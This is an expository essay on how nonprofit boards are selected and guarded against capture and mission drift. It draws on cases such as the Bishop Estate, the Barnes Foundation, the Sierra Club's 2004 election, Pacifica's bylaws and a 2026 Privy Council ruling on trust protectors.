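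As a director, the dean owes loyalty to Larkmoor, not to the university. Aprill and Horwitz note that the governing documents can modify this duty but cannot cancel it. The Charity Commission's *Conflicts of interest* sets the same rule for trustees in England and Wales, and the Scottish regulator, OSCR, applies it specifically to trustees appointed by another organization. OSCR's *Case study* (2016) describes a charity that needed to show its independence from the local council. It advertised for new trustees and had a panel with independent members select them.

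Designees often feel that they have two jobs. Student trustees at American universities have told researchers that they try to do everything the other trustees do while also being the students' voice. Aprill and Horwitz write that a student who votes as the students' delegate is not doing a trustee's job. Universities have tried several ways to avoid this conflict. The University of California gives its student regent a full vote but describes the regent as serving the people of the state. Cooper Union, a college in New York, gives its student representative no formal vote and excuses the student from discussions of matters such as tenure. A representative without a vote can still tell the board what students think but doesn't have to choose between them and the university.

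Conflict-of-interest rules apply to only some of these cases. California's statute on dealings between two corporations covers people who sit on both boards, so it would not apply to the dean in the example, who is an employee of the university and not a trustee. Aprill and Horwitz recommend bylaws that require directors to disclose all conflicts, including those that involve no money of their own. They also suggest that a designee accept these duties in writing before taking the seat. Stepping aside from a vote works less well when designees hold most of the seats, because too few other directors may be left to decide. The attorney general is also unlikely to help, since misplaced loyalty is much harder to prove than self-dealing.

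None of these measures helps a designee who expects to be dismissed for an inconvenient vote. The official comments to the model law allow the documents to limit or eliminate the designator's power of removal. A university that could remove the dean only for misconduct during a fixed term would have less influence over the dean's vote on publication, but it would also have to keep a bad choice for longer. That is probably worthwhile for a founder who values a designee's independence more than the designator's control, though the university could still refuse to reappoint the dean or retaliate in the dean's main job.

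### The Radio Free Europe opinion

A more radical objection is that an outsider should not be able to choose a nonprofit's directors at all. It came up in 1982 over Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, which broadcast to the Soviet bloc. They had begun as two nonprofits secretly funded by the CIA and had since merged into a Delaware corporation with a self-perpetuating board. Congress supplied over 99 percent of the corporation's money. The chair of the federal body that oversaw this funding sat on the board's nominating committee, which had to be unanimous, and so could veto any new director.

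The federal body and the corporation's directors kept disagreeing about the stations' goals. Congress decided that the corporation would get no more money unless it replaced its directors with the members of the federal body, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The corporation's Delaware lawyers advised that this would be unlawful. They argued that directors may not hand over duties central to managing a corporation, and that choosing new directors is one of the most important of these. They added that the president was not part of the corporation and might act on considerations "potentially adverse to the best interests of the corporation".

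The Justice Department's *Presidential Appointment of the Board of Directors of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty* (1982) rejects this argument. Choosing managers is different from managing, since shareholders elect a company's directors without running the company themselves. The rule against handing over management decisions exists mainly to keep control with the shareholders for whom a company is run, and a nonprofit has no shareholders. The opinion also denies that the old board was more likely to protect the stations' purpose, because directors who choose one another have no financial reason to pursue it either.

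Two Delaware cases supported the opposite conclusion. In one, lay trustees had taken over an osteopathic hospital association by voting themselves into its membership, which was open only to osteopaths. In the other, the trustees of the Benwood Foundation had agreed that each would name his own successor, much as the trustees of the Otto Bremer Trust do. A court struck down the agreement after the reason for it had disappeared. The Justice Department read both cases narrowly, as being about arrangements that threatened the organization's purpose or no longer served it.

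The opinion is a prediction about state law by lawyers for the government that wanted the change, and it relies heavily on unusual facts. The president ran the country's foreign policy and the government paid nearly all the bills, so the lawyers could call the president an insider "for all practical purposes". A designator with no money in a nonprofit and no knowledge of its field would have a weaker claim. Statutes like California's have since settled that outsiders may choose directors, but the objection is still sound in one respect, which is that those directors must make the decisions themselves.

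The Justice Department conceded that a U.S. president might care less than a private board about the stations' journalistic independence, but treated this as a policy question, not a legal one. By June 2020 a federal agency oversaw the broadcaster, and President Trump had put Michael Pack in charge of that agency. That month Pack dismissed the broadcaster's president and replaced its directors with himself and a group made up mostly of government officials.

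### Patronage at the Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop left about a tenth of the Hawaiian kingdom's land to found what became the Kamehameha Schools. Her will, which took effect in 1884, named five trustees and directed a majority of the Supreme Court's justices to fill later vacancies, always with Protestants. She presumably expected the kingdom's most senior judges to choose carefully. The justices continued to choose trustees after Hawaii became a republic, then an American territory and then a state, although the court had by then changed greatly.

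By the 1990s the estate was worth perhaps $10 billion and each trustee received about $900,000 a year. Trustees appointed since 1984 included a speaker of the state House, a former president of the state Senate and a former chair of the commission that proposed candidates for the Supreme Court. *Public scrutiny vital in trustee selection* (Smyser, 1997) quotes the federal judge Samuel King as explaining that the Supreme Court justices chose the trustees, the governor chose the justices from the commission's list, and the chief justice helped choose the commission. *Overview of the Bishop Estate Controversy*, a highly critical account from 1998, reports that unsuccessful candidates for the court recalled that commission members had asked them whom they might name as a trustee.

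King and four other prominent residents attacked the system in "Broken Trust", an essay that filled the Star-Bulletin's *Special Edition* (1997) that August. They argued that politics influenced the choice of trustees, and that the public would therefore also suspect the justices' rulings. The justices called the essay inaccurate and distorted in a reply printed as *Justices reject 'Broken Trust' criticisms*. But the attorney general, Margery Bronster, opened an investigation, and several court-appointed officials were soon looking into the estate.

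*Overview of the Bishop Estate Controversy* (1998) describes their findings, which went well beyond high pay. The will required the trustees to spend each year's income on the schools, but they had quietly moved $350 million of it into the permanent fund. They never spent more than about $70 million a year on education, less than 1 percent of the estate's value. Over the three years under review, the estate's investments returned minus 1 percent. Each trustee ran part of the estate like a chief executive, and the one in charge of education had overruled principals and intimidated a student leader. The only trustee with experience of running a large business was a compromise candidate who had not been any justice's first choice.

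Four of the five justices gave up their role in appointing trustees in December 1997. Matsubara (1999), in *Master's Report on the Petition for the Establishment of a Procedure*, explains why nobody could order them to resume it. Hawaii's Supreme Court had ruled in 1917 that the will gave the power to the justices as individuals and not to the court, so they could decline it like any private person. For the same reason, they had never had to follow a known standard or explain their choices. The public therefore had very little of the protection that a court's procedures would have provided, even though the appointments carried a court's name.

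The trustees lost their positions in 1999, after the federal tax authority threatened the estate's tax exemption. One judge permanently removed the trustee in charge of education. Another court temporarily removed her and three colleagues and accepted the fifth trustee's temporary resignation. Judges dismissed the first criminal indictments against two of the trustees. Bronster also lost her post, because the state Senate refused that April to confirm her for a second term.

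Matsubara, a lawyer whom the probate court had asked for advice, considered several replacements for the justices. The attorney general favored judges of the intermediate appeals court. Matsubara objected that they too would be acting as individuals, with the same "naked appointment power". He recommended that the probate court itself appoint the trustees through a public procedure, and the court adopted one in January 2000. The court appoints a seven-person screening committee, which publishes the names of the finalists. The public then has 30 days to comment, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Kamehameha Schools trustees want a fresh review of existing selection process* (2023). After that, the court chooses the trustee.

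The procedure stayed the same for 25 years apart from changes in timing, according to the Hawaii probate court's *Order Approving Amended and Restated Procedure for Trustee Selection* (2025). The committee for the next vacancy named three finalists in November 2025, according to the court's *Minute Order*. A judge still appoints the trustees, but now has to work in public and choose from a list that others have drawn up. The job is also much less lucrative. In 1999 a pay committee recommended $30,000 a year plus $1,500 for each of up to 45 meetings, or at most $97,500 for an ordinary trustee. Because pay and procedure changed at about the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement. King (2007) wrote in *Making it all pono a work in progress* that trustee selection was still controversial ten years after his earlier essay.

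### Dilution at the Barnes Foundation

A board can take control away from an outside body without removing any of its seats, by adding new seats that others fill. Albert Barnes set up a foundation near Philadelphia in 1922 to teach people about art using his own collection, and he required the paintings to stay where he had hung them. Shortly before his death in 1951, he gave Lincoln University, a historically Black university in Pennsylvania, the right to nominate four of the five trustees as the seats came open. Lincoln's nominees gained control around 1989.

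Over the next decade the foundation spent heavily, partly on court fights with its neighbors, and by 2002 its trustees said it was running out of money. Three large foundations offered to help raise $150 million if the collection moved to central Philadelphia and the board grew. The trustees asked a court for permission to do both. Lincoln opposed the larger board at first but dropped its objection in 2003, after the governor and the attorney general helped negotiate a settlement. The state also promised the university tens of millions of dollars for buildings, which critics regarded as payment for its consent.

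Under the settlement, Lincoln could nominate five of the fifteen trustees. It gained a seat, but its share of the board fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. Judge Stanley Ott approved the new board in January 2004 and the collection's move to Philadelphia that December. The collection opened there in 2012.

Barnes could have protected Lincoln's share of the seats better by writing it as a fraction of the board, but wording alone would not have saved it, because a court can change a trust's terms and Lincoln depended on the state for part of its budget. Powerful people could therefore pressure or reward Lincoln for reasons unrelated to Barnes's paintings. It is unclear whether they harmed his mission. The foundation had run low on money while Lincoln's nominees were in charge. Moving the collection broke Barnes's instructions, but the foundation now has money, far more visitors and a gallery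 that reproduces his arrangement of the pictures.

### When the designator changes

A designator can also keep all its power but no longer be the organization the founder trusted. Mayer imagines a donor who had reserved seats on an evangelical foundation's board for the YMCA. As the YMCA drifted from its origins, its designees would probably have taken the foundation with it. The Salvation Army has stayed closer to its origins, but a donor choosing between the two a century ago could only have guessed which one would do so.

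Using several designators reduces the risk if they are unlikely to change together. Three evangelical bodies might all have become more secular over the same century, because they recruited from the same churches and responded to the same changes in society. A church, a Bible publisher and a group of missionary doctors would be somewhat less likely to change together, though they might find it harder to agree.

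The body that appoints trustees may have different aims from the founder's, even if its own aims never change. In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heir to a supermarket fortune, endowed a foundation to support Princeton's school of public affairs and prepare students for government service. Princeton chose four of its seven trustees. Her family sued in 2002, alleging that the university was producing too few foreign-service professionals and trying to mix the foundation's endowment with its own. Princeton denied misusing the money. The parties settled in 2008, before any trial. Princeton kept the endowment but agreed to pay $40 million toward the family's legal costs and $50 million to a new foundation. The case shows the risk of letting one organization both receive the money and choose most of the people who are supposed to check how it is spent.

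### Church colleges that freed their boards

Many American colleges began with trustees elected by a church, and their boards later became self-perpetuating. In *The Dying of the Light* (1998), James Burtchaell, a Catholic priest and former provost of Notre Dame, traced the histories of 17 colleges and universities from seven Christian traditions. Most of them had drifted away from the churches that founded them. The order of events in many of these histories suggests that the drift had a cause other than the change in how trustees were chosen.

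Burtchaell had discussed one example, Vanderbilt University, in an earlier essay. Southern Methodists founded it in 1873. James Kirkland, who became chancellor in 1893, cared more about professors' scholarship than about whether they were Methodists, and he wanted the bishops to have less say. In 1910 the church's General Conference elected three new trustees, but the board refused to seat them. In 1914, after Kirkland had been changing the university for two decades, Tennessee's Supreme Court ruled for the board and the church cut its ties with the university.

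Wake Forest University followed a similar course much later. North Carolina's Baptist convention elected its trustees and used its influence to keep dancing off the campus in 1957. By the time the convention gave up the right to elect them, under a 1986 agreement, the university had already dropped compulsory chapel and was recruiting faculty far beyond the Baptist world. Much of this change happened while the convention still chose every trustee.

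The need for money may have led colleges both to change how they chose trustees and to become more secular. Churches usually paid only a small part of a college's costs, and other donors sometimes attached conditions. From 1906, a foundation set up by Andrew Carnegie paid pensions to professors, but not at colleges under a church's control. Some colleges loosened their church ties to qualify. In those cases the two changes had a common cause, so the fact that they occurred together is little evidence that one led to the other.

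At two universities outside this pattern, a church's formal power to choose trustees did not predict whether the university stayed religious. Two Methodist conferences formally elected two-thirds of Duke University's trustees for decades, yet Duke became about as secular as its rivals. The conferences generally approved names that the university had put forward. To stop a conservative faction of Southern Baptists from taking control of Baylor University in Texas, its trustees amended the charter in 1990 so that the state's Baptist convention would choose only a quarter of the board. Baylor did not then become secular, and in 2002 it adopted a ten-year plan that committed it to a stronger Christian identity.

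The change in how trustees were chosen therefore seems to have followed secularization more often than it caused it. Burtchaell blamed presidents and professors who stopped caring whether new colleagues shared the faith, and churches that did not much mind. His evidence can't settle the cause, since he chose the colleges himself and didn't use a common measure of how religious each one was. Elected seats might also have delayed secularization.

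Losing the seats did make the change harder to reverse. The Southern Baptist Convention kept the right to elect the trustees of its seminaries, and after 1979 its conservative leaders used that right to replace trustees, who then replaced presidents and professors. Conservatives saw this as rescuing the seminaries' mission, while moderates saw it as capture. The convention could do this only because it still elected the trustees. A church that wants to keep this option also needs the right to block changes to the charter, which the Methodist conference behind Southern Methodist University has claimed.

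### Pension funds and savings banks

Statistical studies rely less than case histories do on boards that got into trouble, and the most relevant ones concern institutions that hold other people's money. Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018), in *Political Representation and Governance*, studied about 200 US public pension funds and their private equity investments from 1990 to 2011. State law usually fixes how many of a fund's trustees are state officials, how many are members of the public and how many represent the workers and pensioners. Legislators often set these numbers decades before the investments, so poor returns in the 2000s could hardly have caused a board's makeup.

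Pension funds with more state officials on the board earned lower returns on private equity, whether the officials were appointed by a politician or sat ex officio. This was true even though state officials had relatively strong financial backgrounds. Funds with more of these officials tended to favor investments that made political sense, such as local ones, and did worse where trustees had received more political contributions from the finance industry. Funds with many trustees elected by workers and pensioners also earned less, but the shortfall was smaller. Andonov and colleagues attributed it to those trustees' lack of financial experience.

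The study's comparison group included members of the public whom a governor or another official had appointed, so these trustees also owed their seats to politicians. The study is therefore better evidence against putting the designator's own officials on a board than against outside appointment in general. It is also limited as evidence of cause and effect, because states that reserved many seats for officials may have differed in other ways, such as a tradition of patronage, that would have lowered returns under any board. Private equity was also only a small part of most funds' portfolios.

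Spain's savings banks, the cajas, are closer to nonprofits. They had no shareholders, kept part of their profits as reserves and spent the rest on social and cultural projects. Depositors, employees, founding bodies and local and regional governments shared control of each bank, and until 2010 the law let public authorities hold up to half the votes. Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, compared the careers of the chairs with how their banks' loans fared when the Spanish housing market collapsed. Banks whose chair had previously been a political appointee had significantly worse loans. So did banks whose chair had no postgraduate education or no previous banking experience.

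With only about 45 banks, a few disasters could have had a large effect on these results. In 2009 Caja Castilla-La Mancha, chaired by a former Socialist member of parliament, became the first of them that the Bank of Spain had to take over. The chairs were also not assigned at random. Regional politicians may have kept the tightest hold on their savings banks where the building boom was strongest, and any chair would have struggled with the loans there. The link with education and experience suggests that part of the trouble was whom the politicians chose, not just that they did the choosing.

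Neither study measured whether an institution kept to its purpose. A pension fund exists to pay pensions, so returns are a reasonable measure of its trustees' performance. But a research institute like Larkmoor could earn excellent returns while its research turned into advertising for manufacturers, or lose money on its endowment and still publish everything it found. The cajas' bad loans are weak evidence even about their own charitable work, except that a failed bank can no longer pay for any.

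The way the damage happened probably does carry over to Larkmoor. State officials on pension boards had other goals to serve, and a dean on Larkmoor's board would too. Lincoln University and the Hawaiian justices also had other goals, though they chose trustees rather than serving as trustees themselves. Larkmoor could ask its university to appoint someone from outside the university administration, with a record in the relevant research, for a fixed term. The university would lose some control over its two seats and might then put less effort into filling them.

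## Boards elected by voting members

A founder may prefer to have trustees elected by many people who care about the work, because a university can lose interest in the seats it fills and a church can change its beliefs. Larkmoor's 300 researchers already elect two of its nine directors. If they elected all nine, directors who gave up free research would need votes from the people who use it to win another term.

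### What members can do

Voting members normally elect the whole board and can vote out all of it, whereas a designator controls only its own seats. Members usually must also approve basic changes. In *Dismembering Civil Society*, Brakman Reiser (2003) counts amendments to the articles of incorporation among these changes and cites Massachusetts, which required a two-thirds vote of the members.

A nonprofit's governing documents determine how many decisions its members have a say in. Pacifica Foundation's *Proposed Revised Pacifica Bylaws* (2025) also require the members of this American radio network to approve the sale of any of its broadcast licenses, so the board cannot sell one station to pay another's debts without their approval. One percent of the members can call a special meeting.

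Members often have a legal right to inspect the nonprofit's books and records. In some states they can also sue. The 1987 model law allows them, under certain conditions, to sue the directors on the nonprofit's behalf (a derivative suit). The alumni of the Hershey school had no comparable right when they sued. Few members sue, because any money recovered goes to the nonprofit rather than to them, and lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have little reason to take the case.

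Early state legislators often assumed that a nonprofit would have members, because they had copied their nonprofit laws from company law. A model act of 1964 allowed nonprofits to have no members, and by 2003 nearly every state did too, partly for practical reasons. In 1978 the United Way of California told a state senator that many of its local groups counted every donor as a voting member, although they did not know all the donors' names and in some cases could not find them out. A charity like that may be unable to gather enough votes to approve a merger that everybody wants.

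### One member instead of thousands

Voting membership has become rare among charities, with one exception. Brakman Reiser noted that more nonprofits were becoming the sole member of another nonprofit.

A sole member has the same legal rights as a broad membership but is much better able to use them. It employs people who can read the accounts, it never falls short of a quorum, and it can replace a failing board without persuading thousands of people to vote. It is therefore a good supervisor if it shares the founder's aims, but a dangerous one if it doesn't. If the university became Larkmoor's sole member, it could elect nine deans to the board and then approve a merger with its own engineering school. Three hundred researchers voting as members would probably debate the merger first, and some would ask to see the figures.

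### The social cost of doing without members

Brakman Reiser accepts that a founder who thinks only about one nonprofit will often be right to choose a self-perpetuating board. She worries about the effect on a country when nearly all founders make the same choice.

She argues that associations give people practice in governing themselves. Members learn to speak at meetings and to work with people who outvoted them. They also learn that others will do their share, which makes them readier to cooperate elsewhere. Her main evidence is Robert Putnam's study of the regional governments that Italy created in the 1970s. The regions had the same structure and similar resources, but those with a long history of associations did better on nearly all of his twelve measures of performance. She also cites an American survey by Sidney Verba and colleagues. Of the people who took part in nonpolitical organizations,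 39 percent had attended a decision-making meeting in the past six months, and 19 percent had given a speech or presentation.

This argument works even if members lack the steady attention and information needed to supervise a board well, because even one meeting a year can teach them something about self-government. Brakman Reiser adds that nonprofits receive tax exemptions and public goodwill partly because people believe they strengthen democracy, so a sector run by self-perpetuating boards has a weaker claim to both. She rejects a law that would force every charity to have members, but considers the milder option of varying nonprofits' legal benefits according to how they govern themselves.

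Her own article includes several of the replies. Good government may produce lively associations rather than result from them. People can use the habit of cooperation for bad causes as well as good ones. Verba's survey also found that people with jobs were more likely to practice these skills at work than in a voluntary group. A choir or a soup kitchen brings its volunteers together whether or not they elect its board.

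Members of large nonprofits may also never meet. Pacifica's bylaws do not require an annual meeting, and its members vote by electronic or paper ballot. Someone who ranks a few candidates on a phone gets little practice in running a meeting or trusting a neighbor. The argument is more convincing for a local association whose members vote in the same room. Even there, the benefit goes to society at large, and a founder could accept the argument and still doubt that members would protect the mission.

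### Whether members guard the mission

Members usually joined because they cared about the nonprofit's purpose, and they are far enough from the board not to pick up its habits. Brakman Reiser thinks this may make them better than directors at noticing when the organization has drifted from that purpose. But each member has one vote among hundreds or thousands, and casting it well means reading reports and learning about candidates. Each can reasonably leave that work to the others, or approve whatever slate the directors propose. If most do so, the directors in effect choose their own successors.

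The economists Avner Ben-Ner and Theresa Van Hoomissen wanted to give donors and volunteers votes in proportion to their contributions. But they doubted that enough people would take part, so they proposed a state office that would vote in the supporters' place when too few turned up.

Elections might still remind directors that they answer to somebody. For a study published in Nonprofit Quarterly (2002), a researcher watched about 40 meetings of 12 boards in New York and Connecticut and interviewed 58 board members in 1999 and 2000. More than 70 percent of those interviewed thought they were accountable only to their own board or to no one. Two board presidents said this was because their organizations had no membership. But members of three of the boards could say whom they served, and those boards had surveyed their clients and invited some to meetings to learn what they wanted. A board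 can apparently get some of the benefit of elections without holding them, though 12 boards are too few to show how much.

A bigger survey could compare elected boards with self-perpetuating ones on attendance, outside audits and rules about conflicts of interest. If the elected boards did better, elections might not be the cause, because founders tend to choose a voting membership when they set up trade associations and clubs. Members of those groups have their own money at stake and would watch the board closely under almost any rule for choosing it.

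Such a survey would also measure the wrong thing for a founder who fears mission drift. Larkmoor's directors could attend every meeting, publish audited accounts, declare every conflict of interest and still vote to turn the institute into a consultancy. Good practice is better evidence against self-dealing, which audits and conflict rules are meant to catch, than against mission drift.

### The Sierra Club election of 2004

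The members of the Sierra Club, the largest environmental group in the United States, elect five of its fifteen directors each year. In 2004 several candidates wanted the club to give up its neutrality on immigration and favor lower levels, arguing that population growth damages the environment. They included Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado, and David Pimentel, an entomologist at Cornell. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Election Becomes a Fight Over Sierra Club's Future*, some of these challengers had only recently joined the club, and winning all five seats would have given their side a majority of eight.

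Candidates for the Sierra Club's board did not need the leadership's approval to run. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Bruising Board Fight* reported that a club committee nominated eight candidates, and nine others got onto the ballot by each collecting signatures from at least 360 members. The Nation's *Sierra Club Votes for its Future* describes a group that favored immigration limits and urged its supporters to pay the $25 membership fee and vote. Only 68,500 people, or 8.7 percent of the members, had voted in the previous election.

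These figures give a rough price for a takeover. Even if all 68,500 of those voters had backed the same five candidates, 68,501 new members could have won every open seat by voting for five others. Their fees would have totaled about $1.7 million, compared with the club's annual budget of $95 million. An actual takeover would have cost less, because ordinary voters split their support and some existing members already agreed with the challengers.

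Eleven former presidents of the club warned that outsiders were trying to hijack it. Members who opposed the challengers formed a group called Groundswell Sierra. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization, joined the campaign, and its co-founder Morris Dees ran for the board so he could use his ballot statement to urge members to vote against the challengers.

About 171,000 people voted, the highest turnout in the club's history, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Anti-Immigration Candidates Rejected Sierra Club Election* (2004). Grist's *Sierra Club Members Reject Immigration-Focused Candidates* put turnout at nearly 23 percent of members. The five winners, all from the nominating committee's list, each received more than 100,000 votes. The most successful challenger received just under 16,000.

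The losing side thought the election was unfair. Its supporters told The Washington Times (2004) that the club's staff had tried to intimidate voters by opposing the challengers. In CounterPunch's *The Best Directors Money Can Buy* (2004), a defeated candidate who had spent $27.95 and received 8,333 votes guessed that the winners' side had spent $250,000 to $500,000. That is a rival's estimate, but the incumbents clearly had much better ways to reach members. If a board had drifted from its mission, the same advantage would help it defeat members who wanted to bring it back.

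The margin was so large that campaign spending probably doesn't explain the whole result. A year later the members voted 102,455 to 19,898 against a proposal to support lower immigration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club Members Vote to Stay Neutral in the Immigration Debate*. Most of those who voted seemed to want the club to stay out of the issue.

It is harder to say whether the challengers were attempting capture. Their opponents pointed to outside groups that were recruiting people just to vote. Lamm replied that his concern about population was an environmental one. A person could sincerely hold either view of what protecting the environment requires, and the election could determine only which view more voters preferred.

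The club was also unusually well placed to defend itself. It was famous, the dispute was easy to understand, and newspapers covered it for months. A small research institute would struggle to attract that much attention, and gradual drift seldom produces a single election that everyone recognizes as decisive. By 2016 the club's most popular candidate received only 35,750 votes, according to Sierra Club's *Election Matters* (2016). For the 2027 election, Sierra Club's *Board of Directors Election 2027* requires candidates to have been members for a full year. This rule would keep a newcomer off the ballot, but a group could still recruit voters for a candidate who joined early enough.

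### Pacifica before and after elections

Pacifica has had both a self-perpetuating board and an elected one. It owns five listener-funded radio stations, and its stated purposes include promoting understanding between nations and broadcasting news that other stations neglect. Around 2000, its self-perpetuating board was in open conflict with many listeners and staff. Democracy Now!'s *Pacifica Board Says It Will Resign* (2001) reports that more than a hundred activists came to a board meeting near Washington that November. They demanded that the board's majority resign, that Pacifica adopt a democratic structure, and that the New York station bring back programmers it had fired or banned. The board agreed to be replaced by an interim one.

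New bylaws followed, with a first election in 2003. Listeners and staff at each station elected a local board of 24. The five local boards then chose 20 of the 22 national directors, according to *Pacifica Finally Settles Its Long, Strange Legal Trip*, a Columbus Free Press account by New Day Pacifica, which campaigned to change this system. Listeners who disliked a national decision therefore had to replace local board members and hope that the new ones would replace the directors.

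In 2020 Pacifica's members voted on a proposal to rewrite the bylaws. The supervisor's report, *Pacifica Bylaws Referendum 2020* (Peñaloza, 2020), recorded the highest turnout yet. Still, only 22.9 percent of the 42,491 listener members voted, and 66 percent of those voters rejected the proposal, according to Simply Voting's *Pacifica By-laws Amendment Vote* (2020). It put staff turnout at 51.6 percent, with almost the same share against. Pacifica in Exile's *Pacifica Members Vociferously Reject Anti-Democratic Bylaws Proposal*, written by opponents of the change, says about twice as many people voted as usual, so ordinary elections probably drew little more than a tenth of the listener members.

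New Day's own proposal came to a vote in 2021. By the group's count, it won 55 percent, with more than 6,800 votes in favor. But Pacifica's leaders disputed whether listeners and staff had to approve it separately, and in July Pacifica sued. The lawsuit lasted nearly four years and became a dispute over who was a member. Unpaid staff qualified by working 30 hours in three months, but New Day says its lawyers found that the New York station had no time records.

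The Pacifica dispute ended in court-ordered mediation. According to Hewitt (2025), *Bylaws Action taken at the April 3, 2025 PNB meeting*, the board accepted the 2021 vote as valid and adopted new bylaws that combined parts of New Day's plan with older rules. Some members, including a few directors, objected in the petition *Defend Democracy at Pacifica*, saying that the settlement changed their voting rights without the approvals the existing bylaws required. A judge signed the final judgment in April 2025.

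The new bylaws reduce the national board to 15. Members elect 11 of them directly: four national officers, one representative for each station's listeners and two for the staff. The board chooses the other four, two of them from candidates nominated by Pacifica's affiliated stations. The local boards no longer choose directors and now concentrate on raising money and reaching listeners. For nearly two years, until the new directors take their seats in January 2027, the sitting directors fill any vacancy on the national board themselves, which partly restores the rule that Pacifica's listeners fought to abolish.

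Each side in these disputes cites Pacifica's history. CounterPunch's *The Fight for Independent Non Corporate Radio Flares Up Again* (2021) argues that the old self-selecting board was disastrous and warns against concentrating power again. New Day blames the elected structure for years of gridlock and infighting, and also describes a shrinking audience and strained finances.

Too much else changed from the early 2000s on for the comparison to be conclusive. The activists who demanded elections also wanted a new board majority and the return of dismissed programmers, so the people changed along with the method of choosing the board. Pacifica also gave its staff votes and created local boards with 120 members in all, so some of the gridlock may have come from the new structure's size and layers. Over the next two decades, every radio network had to compete with podcasts and online news. A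 self-perpetuating board would probably have lost listeners too, though it might have responded faster.

Money and audience size are poor measures of how well Pacifica has kept to its purposes. A network could gain listeners by playing pop music, or lose them by broadcasting the neglected news its founders wanted. Comparing Pacifica's program schedules from before and after 2001 would be a better guide.

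In 2020 Pacifica's members stopped a change to the bylaws that a self-perpetuating board could have made by itself. But an elected board needs a reliable list of voters, and a disagreement over who belonged on that list helped keep Pacifica in court until 2025.

Turnout has remained low. Voting in the first election under the new bylaws opened on August 15, 2026. By August 31, with another month of voting scheduled, turnout was 8 percent, below the 10 percent quorum for listeners, according to Pacifica Foundation's *Pacifica Voting Processes* (2026). If a group of members misses its quorum even after an extension, the bylaws require election officials to count the ballots anyway and note the shortfall.

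The new bylaws may also have made a takeover easier. Sierra Club members elect a third of their board each year, so a group that starts with no seats needs at least two elections to win a majority. Pacifica's members will elect 11 of 15 directors at once, every three years. If Pacifica had as many listener and staff members as in 2020 and each group only just met its quorum, about 4,500 people would vote. Slightly more newcomers, spread across the five stations, could outvote them and win the nine seats open to listener votes, a majority of the board. At $25 each, their memberships would cost little more than $110,000, and anyone who volunteered for three hours could join free. Pacifica could make this harder by electing a third of the directors each year, as the Sierra Club does, but it would have to pay for three times as many elections and reach a quorum in each.

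## Protectors and others who can veto a board's decisions

Stopping a rewrite of Pacifica's bylaws in 2020 took the votes of more than 6,000 listeners. A founder can give the same veto to one outsider, such as a protector. That person needs no quorum, and a crowd of new members cannot outvote him or her. But he or she may fall ill, hear of a decision too late, or be unable to afford a lawsuit.

### How to write the powers down

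The founder of a trust can give a protector almost any power. North Dakota's statute on protectors, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2024, lists the usual ones. A trust document may let the protector veto payments, remove or appoint trustees, end the trust, move it to another state's law and name later protectors. It may also let the protector direct payments or change how much each beneficiary receives. A protector with powers like these could redirect the trust's money, so a founder who fears capture would do better to grant only the power to veto decisions and remove trustees.

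In North Dakota, if one of a trust's beneficiaries is a charity, the protector must give the attorney general at least 60 days' notice before changing beneficiaries' interests, removing or appointing a trustee, ending the trust or changing its governing law. The attorney general may waive the notice. The rule does not cover vetoes of payments. It also does not cover the choice of the next protector, so the attorney general may not know who the protector is. As worded, the rule may also not apply to a trust that pursues a purpose without naming any charity.

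In a nonprofit corporation, the veto usually goes in the articles. Klimon explains that the model law of 1987 lets the articles require the approval of a "specified person" for amendments, mergers and dissolution. This person doesn't have to be a member and doesn't gain a member's other rights. California also lets a nonprofit require an outsider's approval for the sale of all or nearly all its assets. The 2008 model law, the newest that Klimon discusses, dropped the provision for a specified person. Founders in a place that has adopted it, such as the District of Columbia, can instead give the veto to a voting member or to a "designated body", whose members take over some of the board's powers along with a director's duties.

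The wording differs between the two legal forms.

| Power | In a trust | In a nonprofit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to amendments | The trustees may amend the trust document only with the protector's written consent | The articles require a specified person's written approval |
| Consent to asset sales | The trustees may not sell certain assets without the protector's written consent | The articles require an outsider's approval for sales above a stated size |
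| Consent to mergers and dissolution | The trustees may not end the trust or move its property to another charity without the protector's consent | The articles require a specified person's written approval |
| Removal of board members | The protector may remove any trustee, or only one who puts the trust's property at risk | The outsider becomes a designator or the sole member, or keeps an express power of removal |
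| Naming of successors | Each protector names the next, and someone else does so if the protector fails to | The articles give the veto to whoever holds a certain office, such as the head of a religious order |

A board can avoid a veto over the sale of "all or nearly all" the assets by selling them a third at a time. Applying the veto to sales that total more than a stated share, such as a tenth of the assets in any two years, prevents this.

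Klimon also advises drafters to make clear whether the outsider may only accept or reject the board's proposals, or may act without the board. If Larkmoor's articles said that its protector, the retired judge, "shall decide on any merger", the judge might claim a right to order one. A better clause would forbid the board to merge or dissolve Larkmoor, or to change its purpose, who appoints its directors or the clause itself, without the judge's prior written consent.

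### Whether a protector may disagree with a lawful decision

Suppose Larkmoor's directors want to add paid consulting to the institute's purpose. They have taken legal advice, disclosed their conflicts of interest and debated the change for months. The judge thinks the change is lawful but a mistake. If a protector's job is only to check that the board acted properly, the judge has to consent. The veto would then stop a dishonest or careless board but not one that had sincerely come to prefer a different mission, which is what a founder worried about drift has most reason to fear.

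Trust lawyers have argued about this for years because trust documents often require a protector's consent without explaining how the protector should decide. The Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for Bermuda, settled the point for one group of trusts in March 2026. Briggs and Richards (2026), in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, describe trusts worth billions of pounds that a family had set up from the 1950s onward. Since the 1990s, the trustees in Bermuda had needed the consent of protectors, two companies in Jersey, to pay out capital or deal in the shares of an important company. The trustees wanted to divide the property between two branches of the family, starting from a split of two-thirds to one-third. The protectors were inclined to refuse because they thought the division unfair, feared it would reduce the value of the shares, and could not tell whether anyone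 could later undo it.

Two Bermudian courts ruled that the protectors could consider only whether reasonable, properly informed trustees could adopt the trustees' plan. The judges saw a protector as a watchdog. They thought that letting protectors also judge the plan's merits would duplicate the trustees' work and could end in deadlock, whereas a court could quickly settle a dispute over whether a plan was lawful.

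The Privy Council reversed them. Briggs and Richards started from the ordinary meaning of a consent requirement, under which the person asked can refuse for any honest reason. If a lease requires the landlord's consent for pets, for example, the landlord may refuse a dog unless the lease or a statute requires the refusal to be reasonable. The family's trust documents specified exactly which decisions needed consent but set no test for giving it, and the judges took that omission to be deliberate.

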